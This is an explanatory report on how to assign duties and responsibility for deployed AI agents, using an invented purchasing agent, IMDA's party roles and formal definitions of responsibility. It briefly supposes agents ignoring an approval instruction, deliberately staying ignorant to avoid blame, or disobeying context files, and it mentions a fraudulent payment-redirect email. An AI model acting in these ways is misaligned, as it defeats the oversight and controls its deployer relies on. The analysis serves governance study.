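# What must be known about an AI agent's deployment to assign duties and responsibility

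## Duties, responsibility and the parties around an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human supervision. There is no consensus definition, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A typical agent uses a large language model to plan and ordinary programs, called tools, to search the web, update a database or send a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to decide how to use, an agent acts directly and may take several more actions before anyone checks.

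Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to settle what it must and must not do, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The agent's instructions rarely settle either question. Legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back or ask for consent, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or who is liable for any harm.

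### The purchasing agent

Much smaller tasks have the same gaps. In an invented example, an employee tells a company's AI purchasing agent to buy 200 laptops for at most $180,000 by Friday, with a $60,000 deposit. The agent finds a supplier offering them at $870 each, or $174,000 in all. Should it send the deposit on Wednesday?

Suppose the company has authorised the agent to place orders, the agent ordered the laptops on Monday, and the contract makes the deposit due on Wednesday. Then the company owes the deposit, and the agent should pay it.

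Suppose also that an email arrived on Tuesday with a new account number for the deposit, from an address the supplier has never used. The company's finance rules forbid payment to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier. The company still owes the deposit, but the agent must not send it to that account.

Or suppose the agent is running in a test environment, and its payment tool is a dummy that returns a confirmation but moves no money. Paying is then harmless, and the testers may well want to see the agent do it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly notes that an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

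The employee's instruction is worded the same way each time. The facts that change the answer are in a contract file, an inbox, a finance manual and a configuration setting. The agent can't work them out from the instruction, but it might look some of them up if it has access.

### Two senses of "duty"

A duty is something an AI agent, or a person answerable for the agent, must do or must not do in stated circumstances. People use the word for two different things.

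One is a requirement built into the system. The vendor of the purchasing agent might write a payment tool that rejects any transfer above $50,000 without a manager's approval code, or might just add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to ask a manager before making such a payment. IMDA separates the deterministic parts of an agentic system, such as rules-based access controls, from the parts where a language model decides. The payment tool belongs to the first group, and the written instruction depends on the second. If the code is correct, the tool applies the rule every time, whereas a language model may usually follow the instruction but occasionally not.

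The companies that train the models also build in requirements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec's core is a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The Model Spec also covers incomplete instructions, where an agent has to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

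The other kind of duty is legal. Under current law, it falls on a person, or on a company or other body that the law treats as a person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares saying that AIs should follow the law to saying that cows should, because no law currently applies to either. *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise describes AI as property that currently has no rights or duties. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose changing this by placing legal duties directly on AI agents.

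The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". He notes that the passage begins with "at present" and that scholars disagree about whether this should change.

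*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the current legal method as tracing every action of an AI system back to a legal person, and through companies to identifiable humans. It also cites a 2016 argument by Shawn Bayern that may reveal a gap in this method. Bayern argues that existing company statutes already allow a limited liability company's operating agreement to give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. Software could then direct a company without new legislation.

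Either kind of duty can be met while the other is broken. If the agent disregards the sentence about managers and pays a genuine deposit on time, it has broken a built-in requirement, but the company has done what it promised the supplier. If the agent follows the sentence while the manager is on a long flight, and Wednesday passes without a payment, the agent has kept to its rules but the company has broken its contract. Whoever writes the duties down needs to mark which kind each one is and, for the legal kind, who owes it.

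### Forward and backward responsibility

The word "responsible" is just as ambiguous. On Tuesday it might describe the finance manager whose job is to phone the supplier about the new account, but on Thursday, after a thief has taken $60,000, people will use it to ask who has to answer for the loss.

Philosophers usually distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) describes forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs, and backward-looking responsibility as being held accountable for something that has occurred. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) also ties forward-looking responsibility to duty.

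The formal literature uses the same words a little differently. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat a situation with several agents as a game. They assess forward responsibility for an outcome by considering every way the game could go, and backward responsibility by considering the way it did go. Forward responsibility in this sense can exist even if nobody has assigned anyone a job, so it is not the same as a duty. In ordinary use, and for writing duties down, forward responsibility means being the one who must ensure that something does or does not happen.

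The same person often carries both kinds, but not always. If the manager never made the call, she may well have to answer for the loss. But if she approved the payment on a screen that didn't show that the account number had changed, the vendor that designed the screen may have to answer for part of the loss, even though nobody there had the job of checking this payment.

The two kinds also require different facts. Before giving the manager her job, the company needs to know that suppliers' account details can change and that she can be reached. Someone deciding afterwards who answers for the loss needs to know what was in the email, what was on the screen, and who saw it.

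Some arrangements try to cover both. IMDA describes a company whose agents buy goods while humans review the purchases only once a week. The company might negotiate a contractual right to reverse any purchase within a week, so that the review can still undo a mistake. This would help if the purchasing agent ordered the wrong laptops, but not against the thief, because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it.

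### The parties and what each controls

Several organisations were involved in that payment. IMDA's paper came from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who met between March and May 2026. The group sorted the people and organisations around an agent into seven categories and listed what each controls. The table below follows that list and adds a column for the laptop purchase.

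| Party | In the laptop purchase | What it typically controls | What it typically does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose language model does the planning | Training data and methods, safety evaluations, guardrails in the model, stated limits on use | How others fine-tune, prompt and use the model |
| Tooling provider | The firm that runs the payment interface | How the tool works, its access controls, rate limits and security | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
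| Platform provider | The service on which the vendor built the agent | Terms of use, the models and applications on offer, security of the platform | What agents people build there and how they use them |
| System provider | The vendor that sells the purchasing agent | Standing instructions, sequence of steps, choice of tools, approval and monitoring features | How the customer uses the agent, and the quality of the customer's data |
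| Deployer | The company that wants the laptops | The agent's permissions, its access to company data, extra guardrails, procedures for human oversight | Design flaws in the system, outages of outside tools |
| End user | The employee who gives the instruction | The goal and limits in the prompt, monitoring, approvals at set points | Design flaws in the system, outages of outside tools |
| Third party | The laptop supplier, or anyone else the purchase affects | Very little: it may challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Every decision made in building and running the agent |

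The group offers these roles as archetypes rather than precise legal definitions. Its longer working list separates out two more, one for firms that provide the software coordinating a multi-step workflow and one for firms that operate it. One organisation can also hold several roles. If the company had built its purchasing agent in-house, it would be both system provider and deployer, and it could no longer blame a vendor for bad design.

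Control also varies within a row. A model developer that serves its model over the internet can cut off a customer who misuses it, but not after people have downloaded the model. A deployer that commissions a custom agent has a different level of control from one that buys a product off the shelf.

From model developer to end user, the parties in the table tend to know more about the particular use and have less power to change the agent's basic behaviour. The model developer can retrain the model but doesn't know that this company has a rule about changed bank accounts, while the employee may know the rule but can't retrain the model. IMDA's group thought that responsibility should generally follow an actor's control, its access to information and its closeness to end users. In the laptop purchase, control points to the model developer and access to information points to the employee.

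These names can mean different things in other sources. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the organisation that operates an AI system and serves it to users, such as Microsoft when it uses OpenAI's models in its products. That organisation is closer to a system provider on IMDA's list. IMDA's usage is more convenient for assigning duties because it separates the firm that sells an agent from the firm that uses it for its own purposes.

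Two further terms describe a party's relation to the agent rather than its place in the supply chain. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the company buying the laptops. A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent that the agent deals with but does not act for, here the supplier. Counterparties are one kind of third party. Many other third parties never deal with the agent, such as a rival customer who loses out on the last 200 laptops.

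The AI company Anthropic draws a similar line in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The document defines a model's principals as those whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and users. This is wider than the ordinary sense of "principal", since a Claude-based purchasing agent would not be buying laptops for Anthropic. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. The model should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It should treat instructions in an email or a document as information, not as commands. On that approach, Tuesday's email is only evidence that somebody wants $60,000 sent to a new account.

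### Deployment context and visibility

The deployment context is the set of facts about an agent's environment, counterparties and resources in a particular use. Facts about the environment include whether the agent acts in a live or test system, and which company rules and which country's law apply. Facts about a counterparty, such as a supplier, include who it is, whether an email really came from it, and what it has agreed to. Resources are whatever the agent can draw on, such as its tools, credentials, data and budget. A context record is a written list of these facts for one deployment.

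The record has to belong to the deployment, because facts about the model don't go far enough. The same language model can sit behind a read-only assistant or behind an agent with authority to change a company's records, as *AI-GRACE* (2026) points out, and an evaluation of the model alone can't show whether either use is justified. *Agent Reliability Profiles* also takes the deployment as its unit. Its minimum description covers:

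- the model and its version
- the software around the model and its policy settings
- the tools
- the credentials and roles
- the operating environment
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

Under this approach, replacing the purchasing agent's dummy payment tool with a live one creates a different deployment, even if the model is unchanged. The list covers environment and resources well, but it has no entry for outside suppliers or customers, so on its own it would not have revealed the problem with Tuesday's email.

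Much of the current discussion of these facts goes back to a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They distinguish this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Kolt, who cites the paper, makes visibility one of his three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability.

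One argument for looking at deployed agents is that testing before release can't account for what happens later. Users and deployers may fine-tune a system, connect it to outside tools, or structure the calls to it so that it pursues goals more effectively. Two agents that share an underlying system may have different tools and prompts.

Chan and colleagues assess three ways of getting information about an AI agent's deployment. Agent identifiers are data attached to an agent's actions that show which agent acted and, in fuller versions, the people or organizations behind it. Real-time monitoring flags problems while the agent is running. Activity logs record the agent's inputs, actions and results for use after an incident.

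Their four questions only partly match the deployment context. "Where" is roughly the environment, "how" includes the tools, and "by whom" covers the deployer and the user. "Why" is the goal, which is the only thing the instruction supplies in the laptop case. None of the four directly covers the parties the agent deals with, but the paper suggests that an identifier might be visible to the other party in a transaction. It also suggests that an "agent card", which attaches extra information to the identifier, might list people with whom the agent has interacted.

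Collecting all this information can intrude on users' privacy, because once agents act for people across many activities, a record of what an agent did is close to a record of what its user did. Chan and colleagues therefore propose collecting more detail when the risk is higher, and they suggest that agents trading on financial markets might need monitoring at least as strict as human traders face.

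## Deciding which facts a duty depends on

A context record could easily grow too long to use. The facts about the purchasing agent's deployment include the laptops' screen size, the supplier's home city and the make of the server behind the payment tool, and most of these don't affect what the agent must do.

A working test is to take one duty, change one fact at a time, and see whether anything important changes with it. A fact belongs in the record if changing it would change:

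- whether anyone owes the duty
- whether the agent can fulfil it
- whether the agent could know what to do
- whether anyone could detect a breach
- who answers for a breach

The test is a practical device and comes from no statute or paper, though research on responsibility supports the items on ability and knowledge.

### Testing the deposit

The company has a duty to pay the supplier's $60,000 deposit on Wednesday. If the payment tool enforces the $50,000 limit, the agent needs a manager's approval code to make the payment.

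| Fact | If it were different | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| The contract makes the deposit due on Wednesday | It makes the deposit due on delivery | The company owes nothing on Wednesday |
| A manager is available to issue an approval code | She is on a flight until Thursday | The agent can't pay in time |
| The supplier answers its phone | Its office is closed | The agent can't check a new account number |
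| The payment tool logs the account it paid | It logs only the amount | The company can't see from the log that the money went astray |
| The approval screen shows that the account number has changed | It shows only the supplier's name | The vendor may have to answer for part of any loss |

Each duty needs its own list of facts. The price of each laptop doesn't belong on the list for the duty to pay the deposit, because the deposit would still be $60,000 and due on Wednesday if the price were $880 instead of $870. But the price does belong on the list for the duty to spend at most $180,000, which the company would break by paying more than $900 a laptop.

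The test can miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, if the deposit were $40,000, it would make no difference where the manager was. Going through the list again with pairs of facts is therefore worthwhile, especially where a rule has a threshold. The test also works only on facts that somebody has thought of. A company that never imagined a supplier's account number could change would not test it.

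Contracts and law mostly determine whether anyone owes a duty, and whether anyone can detect a breach depends mostly on how the logs are designed. Ability and knowledge are harder to determine, because one of the actions available to an agent may avoid a harm even though the agent can't tell which one.

### Could the agent have done otherwise?

Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in a 1969 paper and pointed out its limits, for example when someone acts under coercion.

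Computer scientists have put the principle in a form they can check. According to *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), a series of papers since 2013 has taken "could have done otherwise" to mean having a strategy that avoids the harm whatever the other agents do. A strategy here is a plan for every situation that might arise.

Whether an agent can use a strategy depends on what it can see. In a game of imperfect information, some players don't know the exact state of the game. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) gives the example of poker, where players can't see each other's cards. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) points out that a player can't follow a strategy that prescribes different moves in situations she can't tell apart. For example, a poker player can't follow the rule "fold if the other hand is better" because she doesn't know what the other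 hand is. Researchers call a strategy "uniform" if it prescribes the same move in every situation that looks the same to the player.

Baier and colleagues draw such a game as a tree. At each branching point, called a state, either a player or chance picks what happens next. A play is one complete way the game can go, drawn as a path from the root to a tip, and a label at the tip records whether the harm occurred. An information set is a group of states that offer a player the same options and that the player can't tell apart when choosing.

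They use this to define three kinds of responsibility. Each applies to a group of one or more players, and only if no smaller group within it also qualifies.

A group has forward responsibility for a harm if it has a strategy that prevents the harm however the game goes.

Strategic backward responsibility concerns one play that ended in harm. A group has it if, at some point in that play, the group had a strategy that would have prevented the harm from every state it couldn't rule out at that moment (its information set).

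Causal backward responsibility drops the condition about knowledge. It depends on whether the group could have avoided the harm by acting differently, with the other players' strategies and the chance outcomes held fixed. This is the "but-for" test of causation, which is met when the harm would not have happened but for what the group did.

In one of the paper's examples, the ten marksmen in a firing squad know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but not which one. If all ten fire, the marksman with the live bullet is causally responsible for the death. He isn't strategically responsible on his own, because as far as he knew, the bullet could have been in another rifle, so holding his fire might not have prevented the death. Only the ten together had a sure way to prevent it.

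Baier and colleagues also prove that, if no player forgets what it has seen and done, a party with a sure way to prevent a harm will be strategically responsible for every play in which the harm happens. So if the company gives one party the means and the information to be certain of preventing a bad payment, there will always be someone to hold responsible if one is made.

### Two accounts that look the same

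In a variation of the laptop story, the agent goes to pay the deposit and finds two entries for the supplier in the company's records, A and B, with different account numbers. A thief planted one of them. Both list the same name, address and bank, and nothing the agent can look up shows which is genuine. It has to pay one or the other.

| Action | If A is genuine | If B is genuine |
|---|---|---|
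| Pay A | The supplier gets $60,000 | The thief gets $60,000 |
| Pay B | The thief gets $60,000 | The supplier gets $60,000 |

Each column has a safe payment, but neither payment is safe in both columns. Suppose B is genuine and the agent pays A. The agent is causally responsible for the loss, because paying B would have avoided it. But it isn't strategically responsible, because the two columns form a single information set and a preventing strategy would have to work in both. Tossing a coin isn't a preventing strategy either, because the definition requires every possible play to avoid the loss and the coin might select the wrong payment.

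If the only players are the agent and chance, nobody is strategically responsible for the missing $60,000. Baier and colleagues call this a responsibility void. Adding the thief as a player removes the void, since he could have left the records alone. This is correct, but it doesn't much help a company that can't find him.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information*, reach the same verdict in a traffic case. A self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car on the other road can avoid a collision by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, so she is responsible under the plain principle. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to agree. On their definition, someone is to blame for an outcome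 only if a single choice would have prevented it in every starting situation they couldn't distinguish from the real one.

That claim is about blame and doesn't determine who pays. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, a company could still have to compensate someone for a payment its agent had no way to get right.

Under their definition, an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it knew before acting that it would be to blame if that outcome occurred. So on this view blame never depends on a fact hidden from the agent at the time. When writing duties, the company can therefore work out in advance which losses it could blame on the agent, as long as it knows what the agent will be able to see and do.

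All of this applies only if the accounts look strictly identical to the agent. If the thief had misspelled the supplier's name by one letter, and the agent could read both entries, the two columns would no longer be a single information set, even though a language model might well overlook the letter. The formal definitions don't specify whether "can't tell apart" includes "would probably not notice", so whoever draws the game has to decide. Baier and colleagues lean towards the strict reading because they want their model to reflect the idea that an agent should have known the information available to it.

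### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) also makes responsibility depend on knowledge as well as power. Under its definition, a group is responsible for a state of affairs if it occurs and the group "was able (had a strategy) to preclude it given their knowledge". Later work interprets this as requiring the agent to have a strategy that prevents the state of affairs and to know which strategy that is.

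The purchasing agent meets only part of this condition. It knows that one of the two payments is safe, but not which one. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes knowledge *de dicto*, which is knowing that some successful strategy exists, from knowledge *de re*, which is knowing that a particular strategy will succeed. The agent has only *de dicto* knowledge.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues' formal definition requires a uniform strategy, but that strategy only has to work from the actual state. "Always pay B" is uniform because it prescribes the same payment in both columns, and it would have worked because B happened to be genuine. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the agent responsible, even though the agent had no way to know that B was the right choice.

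*Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes a stricter way of counting that fixes this problem. It includes every path that starts from a state the agent can't distinguish from the real one. "Always pay B" fails this test because it sends the money to the thief if A is genuine. Software that implements the 2019 definition should use the stricter count, or it will assign blame to agents for guessing wrong.

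### Adding a phone call

If the agent could phone the supplier before paying, and the supplier would always answer and confirm the right account, the table would need another row.

| Action | If A is genuine | If B is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, then pay the account the supplier confirms | The supplier gets $60,000 | The supplier gets $60,000 |

This strategy is uniform because the agent makes the same call in both cases and can tell them apart by the time it has to choose an account. The strategy is safe in both columns, so an agent that skips the call and pays the thief is now strategically responsible. It also had forward responsibility from the start. The accounts are the same as before and the agent knew just as little when it paid, but this time it could have found out which case it was in.

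A radio signal has the same role in Naumov and Tao's traffic case. They replace the human driver with a self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed. The car can work out that it should accelerate, and if it slows down instead, it is to blame for the collision.

So the context record for this duty should include the supplier's phone number and whether the agent can make calls or get an employee to make them. Under the definitions above, these facts determine whether the agent is responsible at all. The cost of a call and when it is worth making are separate questions.

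Having the option to pay nobody would also make the agent responsible for the thief's gain, because paying nobody keeps the money from the thief in both columns. But if the harm is that the supplier doesn't have its deposit by the end of Wednesday, paying nobody guarantees that harm, so the option wouldn't make the agent responsible for it. *Peer Oversight* notes that anyone applying these definitions has to specify the harmful outcome. A duty "not to pay a fraudster" and a duty "to pay the supplier on time" depend on different facts, even when the same transfer would breach both.

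The bigger difficulty is that real phone calls can fail. The supplier might not pick up, or the thief might have changed the phone number in the records too. If there is any chance that the call fails and the agent then has to guess, phoning no longer prevents the harm in every play, so the agent again has no strategic responsibility, even if the call would have worked 99 times in 100. This is hard to accept, because an agent that skips a check with a 99% success rate seems quite blameworthy.

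Some recent work uses probabilities for such cases. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, where each might fail to stop even if it brakes. They give each car a numerical share of responsibility based on how much its choices raised the probability of a crash. If neither car brakes, the one with better brakes gets a larger share, because it had a better chance of stopping. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) propose a logic that combines probability with knowledge, time and strategic power. On this approach, a phone call that usually works would count for nearly as much as one that always does, but someone would have to estimate how often suppliers answer and record that too.

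### Choosing not to know

If responsibility requires knowledge, an agent might escape it by not finding out the facts. For example, it could leave the email unread or skip the phone call, then claim that it couldn't tell the accounts apart.

The definition of strategic responsibility already rules out the simplest version of this, because a preventing strategy counts if it was available at any point in the play, not just at the last step. Suppose the supplier offers on Monday to confirm its account number by phone, and the agent declines. On Wednesday the supplier's office is closed, and the agent guesses wrong. The agent had no safe option on Wednesday, but on Monday it could have taken the call and paid the account the supplier confirmed. That was a safe strategy, so the agent is responsible for the loss.

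This only works if whoever judges the case starts the game on Monday. It also relies on Baier and colleagues' explicit assumption that the players understand the game they are in. An agent that did not know the call was about payment details would have a better excuse.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, raise a different problem with self-chosen ignorance. Their agent can knowingly enter a state of "confusion", where it can't tell which of two positions it is in. No single action would work in both positions, so under the usual definition, an agent that takes this route has no strategy. But the agent can foresee that, in its actual position, any action will lead to a point where it again knows how to reach the good outcome.

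For example, the purchasing agent might end its session after the phone call, knowing that it will restart with no memory of the call but will see a note with the confirmed account before it can pay anyone. The deposit is still safe even though the agent temporarily forgets the call. Naumov and Tao argue that such an agent knows how to prevent the harm. If it doesn't take this route and the harm happens, it should be responsible. They therefore add a rule that an agent doesn't need to know how to act at a given point if every action available there leads to success.

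The paper's agent isn't using ignorance as an excuse, because it has to pass through confusion to reach the good outcome. The paper shows that a definition can excuse an agent too easily by treating any loss of knowledge as a loss of control. It doesn't settle how to judge an agent that makes itself ignorant and then can't prevent the harm. It is still better to judge that agent as of the moment when it could have stayed informed.

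Naumov and Tao accept the objection that an agent with perfect recall would never get confused in this way, since it would remember what it had just done. They also accept that most decision procedures don't make people forget. But some do. A judge may tell a jury to disregard testimony, and a hiring committee may have to ignore anything outside the application. Software agents can forget too, since many start each session with only the notes that somebody chose to keep. What the agent retains between sessions is therefore a fact that passes the test.

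Often someone other than the agent makes the choice that leaves it ignorant. Suppose the company disables the agent's phone access to save money, and the agent then pays the thief. The agent never had a safe option. If the agent counts as a player that might or might not have used the phone, then the company and the agent are strategically responsible only as a pair, because the company could provide the phone but couldn't guarantee that the agent would use it. If the agent counts as fixed software that would certainly have made the call, the company alone is responsible. The second description fits current law better, because the law doesn't treat the agent as a person who could share the responsibility.

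### What the agent must know and what a judge must know

So far the verdicts have come from a judge who can see the whole tree, including which account was genuine and what the agent could tell. Yazdanpanah and colleagues acknowledge that they take the standpoint of an "omniscient" judge. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, note that assigning responsibility under their definition requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, which they call "a very strong demand", particularly when some agents are human.

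The judge, meaning anyone who later decides who is responsible for a loss, needs to know different facts than the agent does. On Wednesday the agent needs to know which account is genuine, or how to find out. By Friday the supplier has complained, so the judge probably knows which account was the thief's. The judge also needs to know what the agent could see on Wednesday, which may be much harder to establish.

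*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines an agent's "epistemic access" to an outcome as the probability of that outcome if the agent takes a certain action, given what the agent had observed and its internal state when it acted. If the accounts are equally likely to be genuine, the probability that paying A sends the money to the thief is 0.5. If the supplier has just confirmed account B by phone, it is close to 1. A judge who uses what everyone knows by Friday will put the probability at 1 in both cases, and so will treat an unlucky guess like a reckless payment.

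Even a perfect record of Wednesday can't show whether a phone call would have prevented the loss. The judge has to know whether the supplier would have answered, and nobody called. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) handles this problem in its definitions by separating the history, which is what actually happened, from the environment's strategy, which is how the world would have responded to anything the agent might have done. A history is usually consistent with many such strategies.

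They also distinguish responsibility with and without an excuse. In one of their examples, a robot must make sure a plant gets water exactly once in a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot could have prevented the second watering by leaving the plant to the rain, so it is responsible in a weak sense. But if the day had stayed dry, the plant would have had no water without the robot, so the robot has an excuse. Its responsibility is "inexcusable" only if an alternative would have prevented the bad outcome and would also have done at least as well as its actual choice in every circumstance it had to allow for.

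This handles unreliable phone calls better than strategic responsibility does. Suppose the agent must pay by the end of Wednesday, and it pays account A without calling. It could have phoned first, paid the confirmed account if the supplier answered, and paid A if nobody did. If a call can't produce a wrong answer, this plan is never worse than paying A without calling, and it is better whenever account B is genuine and the supplier answers. So the agent has no excuse if the supplier would have answered, but it has one if the supplier wouldn't have, because it would have paid A even after calling.

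The verdict then depends on whether the supplier would have answered a call that never took place. When only the history is available, De Giacomo and colleagues attribute responsibility if the agent would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits the history. The agent would therefore be responsible unless something shows that the supplier would not have answered. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest two similar attitudes for a judge with incomplete information, though they leave the details to later work. A credulous judge would hold a group responsible if it is responsible under some of the possible histories, and a cautious judge only if it is responsible under all of them. Without evidence about whether the supplier would have answered, a credulous judge would blame the agent for the lost deposit and a cautious judge would not.

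Better records make the two judges more likely to agree. If the supplier can show that it answered every call on Wednesday, both would probably reach the same conclusion. Even a complete log of the agent's own actions won't contain that information, so the company has to get it from the supplier, or write down the supplier's office hours and a tested phone number before the agent starts work. The agent must have access to any facts it needs to pay correctly before it makes the payment. Facts that only a judge needs can be kept in a file that the agent never opens, as long as someone decides to keep them before there is a dispute.

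## Describing the environment and the agent's resources

The environment part of a context record covers which systems are live, which are in scope, whose rules apply, what the company can undo, and what may change during the run.

Some of an agent's tools may be live while others are not. The purchasing agent, for example, might send real emails to suppliers while its payment tool is still a dummy. Testers often want this mixture. IMDA's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends testing in conditions close to production, but also weighing realism against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early. When Google and Singapore government agencies trialled an agent that tests the safety of chatbots, they ran it against real chatbots but kept some of them in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The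 record therefore needs to state whether each tool is live and how somebody checked. For the payment tool, sending $1 and seeing whether it arrives is better evidence than the name of a setting.

Scope is a list of systems and what the agent may do in each. For example, an agent with read-only access to the supplier database can't damage it, but one with write access can change an account number. The list is harder to draw up for a computer-use agent, which works a screen and browser much as a person would. Its only tool is the computer, so a list of tools doesn't define its scope, and the record has to list websites and accounts instead. An agent's behavior is also less certain when it moves between systems. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents that come with outside software to that software by default, because their behavior across several platforms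 may be untested.

The rules for the laptop purchase are in the finance manual, the contract and the law that governs the contract. The record should give the version of each. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires and found that it gave inaccurate answers when its files included expired versions of a document. The company fixed this by attaching version numbers and expiry dates to the documents, so the agent received only current ones.

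The company can undo some of the agent's actions but not others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by reversibility. Drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. Some actions are reversible only for a while, such as a trade with a cancellation window, so the entry should say how long the company has to reverse an action as well as whether it can. The entry should also say whether the company can reverse the action's consequences, not just the change to its data. The agent can delete a laptop order from the company's own database, but the supplier may still hold the company to the contract.

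Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests, set the agent's autonomy according to how reversible its actions are. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets and similar requests itself (60% of the total). It needs an engineer's approval for partly reversible changes (30%), and it doesn't handle security changes or releases of live software (10%).

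Some facts, such as the supplier's stock or the company's bank balance, will change while the agent is working. For these, the record should include where to find the current value and how often to check it, because a value written on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday.

### Purdue University's files for agents

RCAC, the research computing centre at Purdue University, writes environment descriptions of this kind for AI agents that work on its computing clusters. RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* reproduces all five short files for the Gautschi cluster, which cover the operating environment, storage, software, job scheduling, and policies. RCAC says the files are meant to correct the details that general-purpose models most often get wrong.

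Each rule combines a fact, the correct command or location, a prohibition and a reason. For example, an agent must not run heavy work on the computers that users log in to, because many people share them and heavy work would slow the system for everyone. One storage area has no backup, and the centre deletes files there after 60 days without activity, so an agent must not leave anything there that the user wants to keep.

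The files list commands for checking numbers that change, such as storage quotas and account balances, instead of the numbers themselves. They also include an instruction for the agent to run these commands before planning anything.

One heading in the policy file is "Containers are not a sandbox here". A container is a package that runs a program separately from the rest of a computer, and people often use one to try out risky software. But on Gautschi, containers connect automatically to the user's real files and can change them. The instruction the agent received doesn't mention this, so an agent that assumed it was safe to experiment inside a container could delete months of research.

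Accurate files help an agent only if it reads them. A newer page, RCAC's *Shared Context*, explains that none of the supported agent programs loads the files automatically. The user has to connect them once on each cluster, and shouldn't copy them into a working folder because the copy will go out of date. Some of the programs have a command that shows whether the file has loaded. A company that keeps a context record for its purchasing agent should likewise check that the agent has loaded it.

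Even an agent that has read the files may not obey them, since they are instructions to a language model. RCAC used to publish settings that blocked the most dangerous operations, but it has retired them and now links to each program's own permission controls. It asks users to make their agents stop for confirmation before deleting files or doing anything else that is hard to undo.

### The operational design domain

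In self-driving vehicle engineering, a system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which it should work properly. A vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather might not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its developers specify the roads and weather they designed it for.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argued that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks without first choosing a use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. One of her categories is assets, including computing power, data, tools, staff and money. These overlap with an agent's resources, but she lists them as things an organisation needs to protect. The laptop budget is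 both a resource and an asset, because the agent can spend it and could also lose it.

Three papers from 2026 adapt the idea to agents that run on language models. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain as the situations in which someone has certified the agent to act. It describes the domain along five dimensions, which the table applies to the laptop purchase.

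| Dimension | What it covers | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles, movement | Hardly anything |
| Perceptual | Which sensors work, and how well they can see | Whether the agent can read scanned invoices and full email addresses |
| Contextual | Time of day, who is present, access restrictions | Whether the bank is open and the manager is available |
| Governance | Who may authorise what, and where policies apply | The finance rule on changed accounts |
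| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy | Which staff details the agent must not send to a supplier |

The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions come from existing work on operational design domains (ODDs). Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because language-model agents work inside institutions. For office work, governance probably matters more than any of the original three dimensions.

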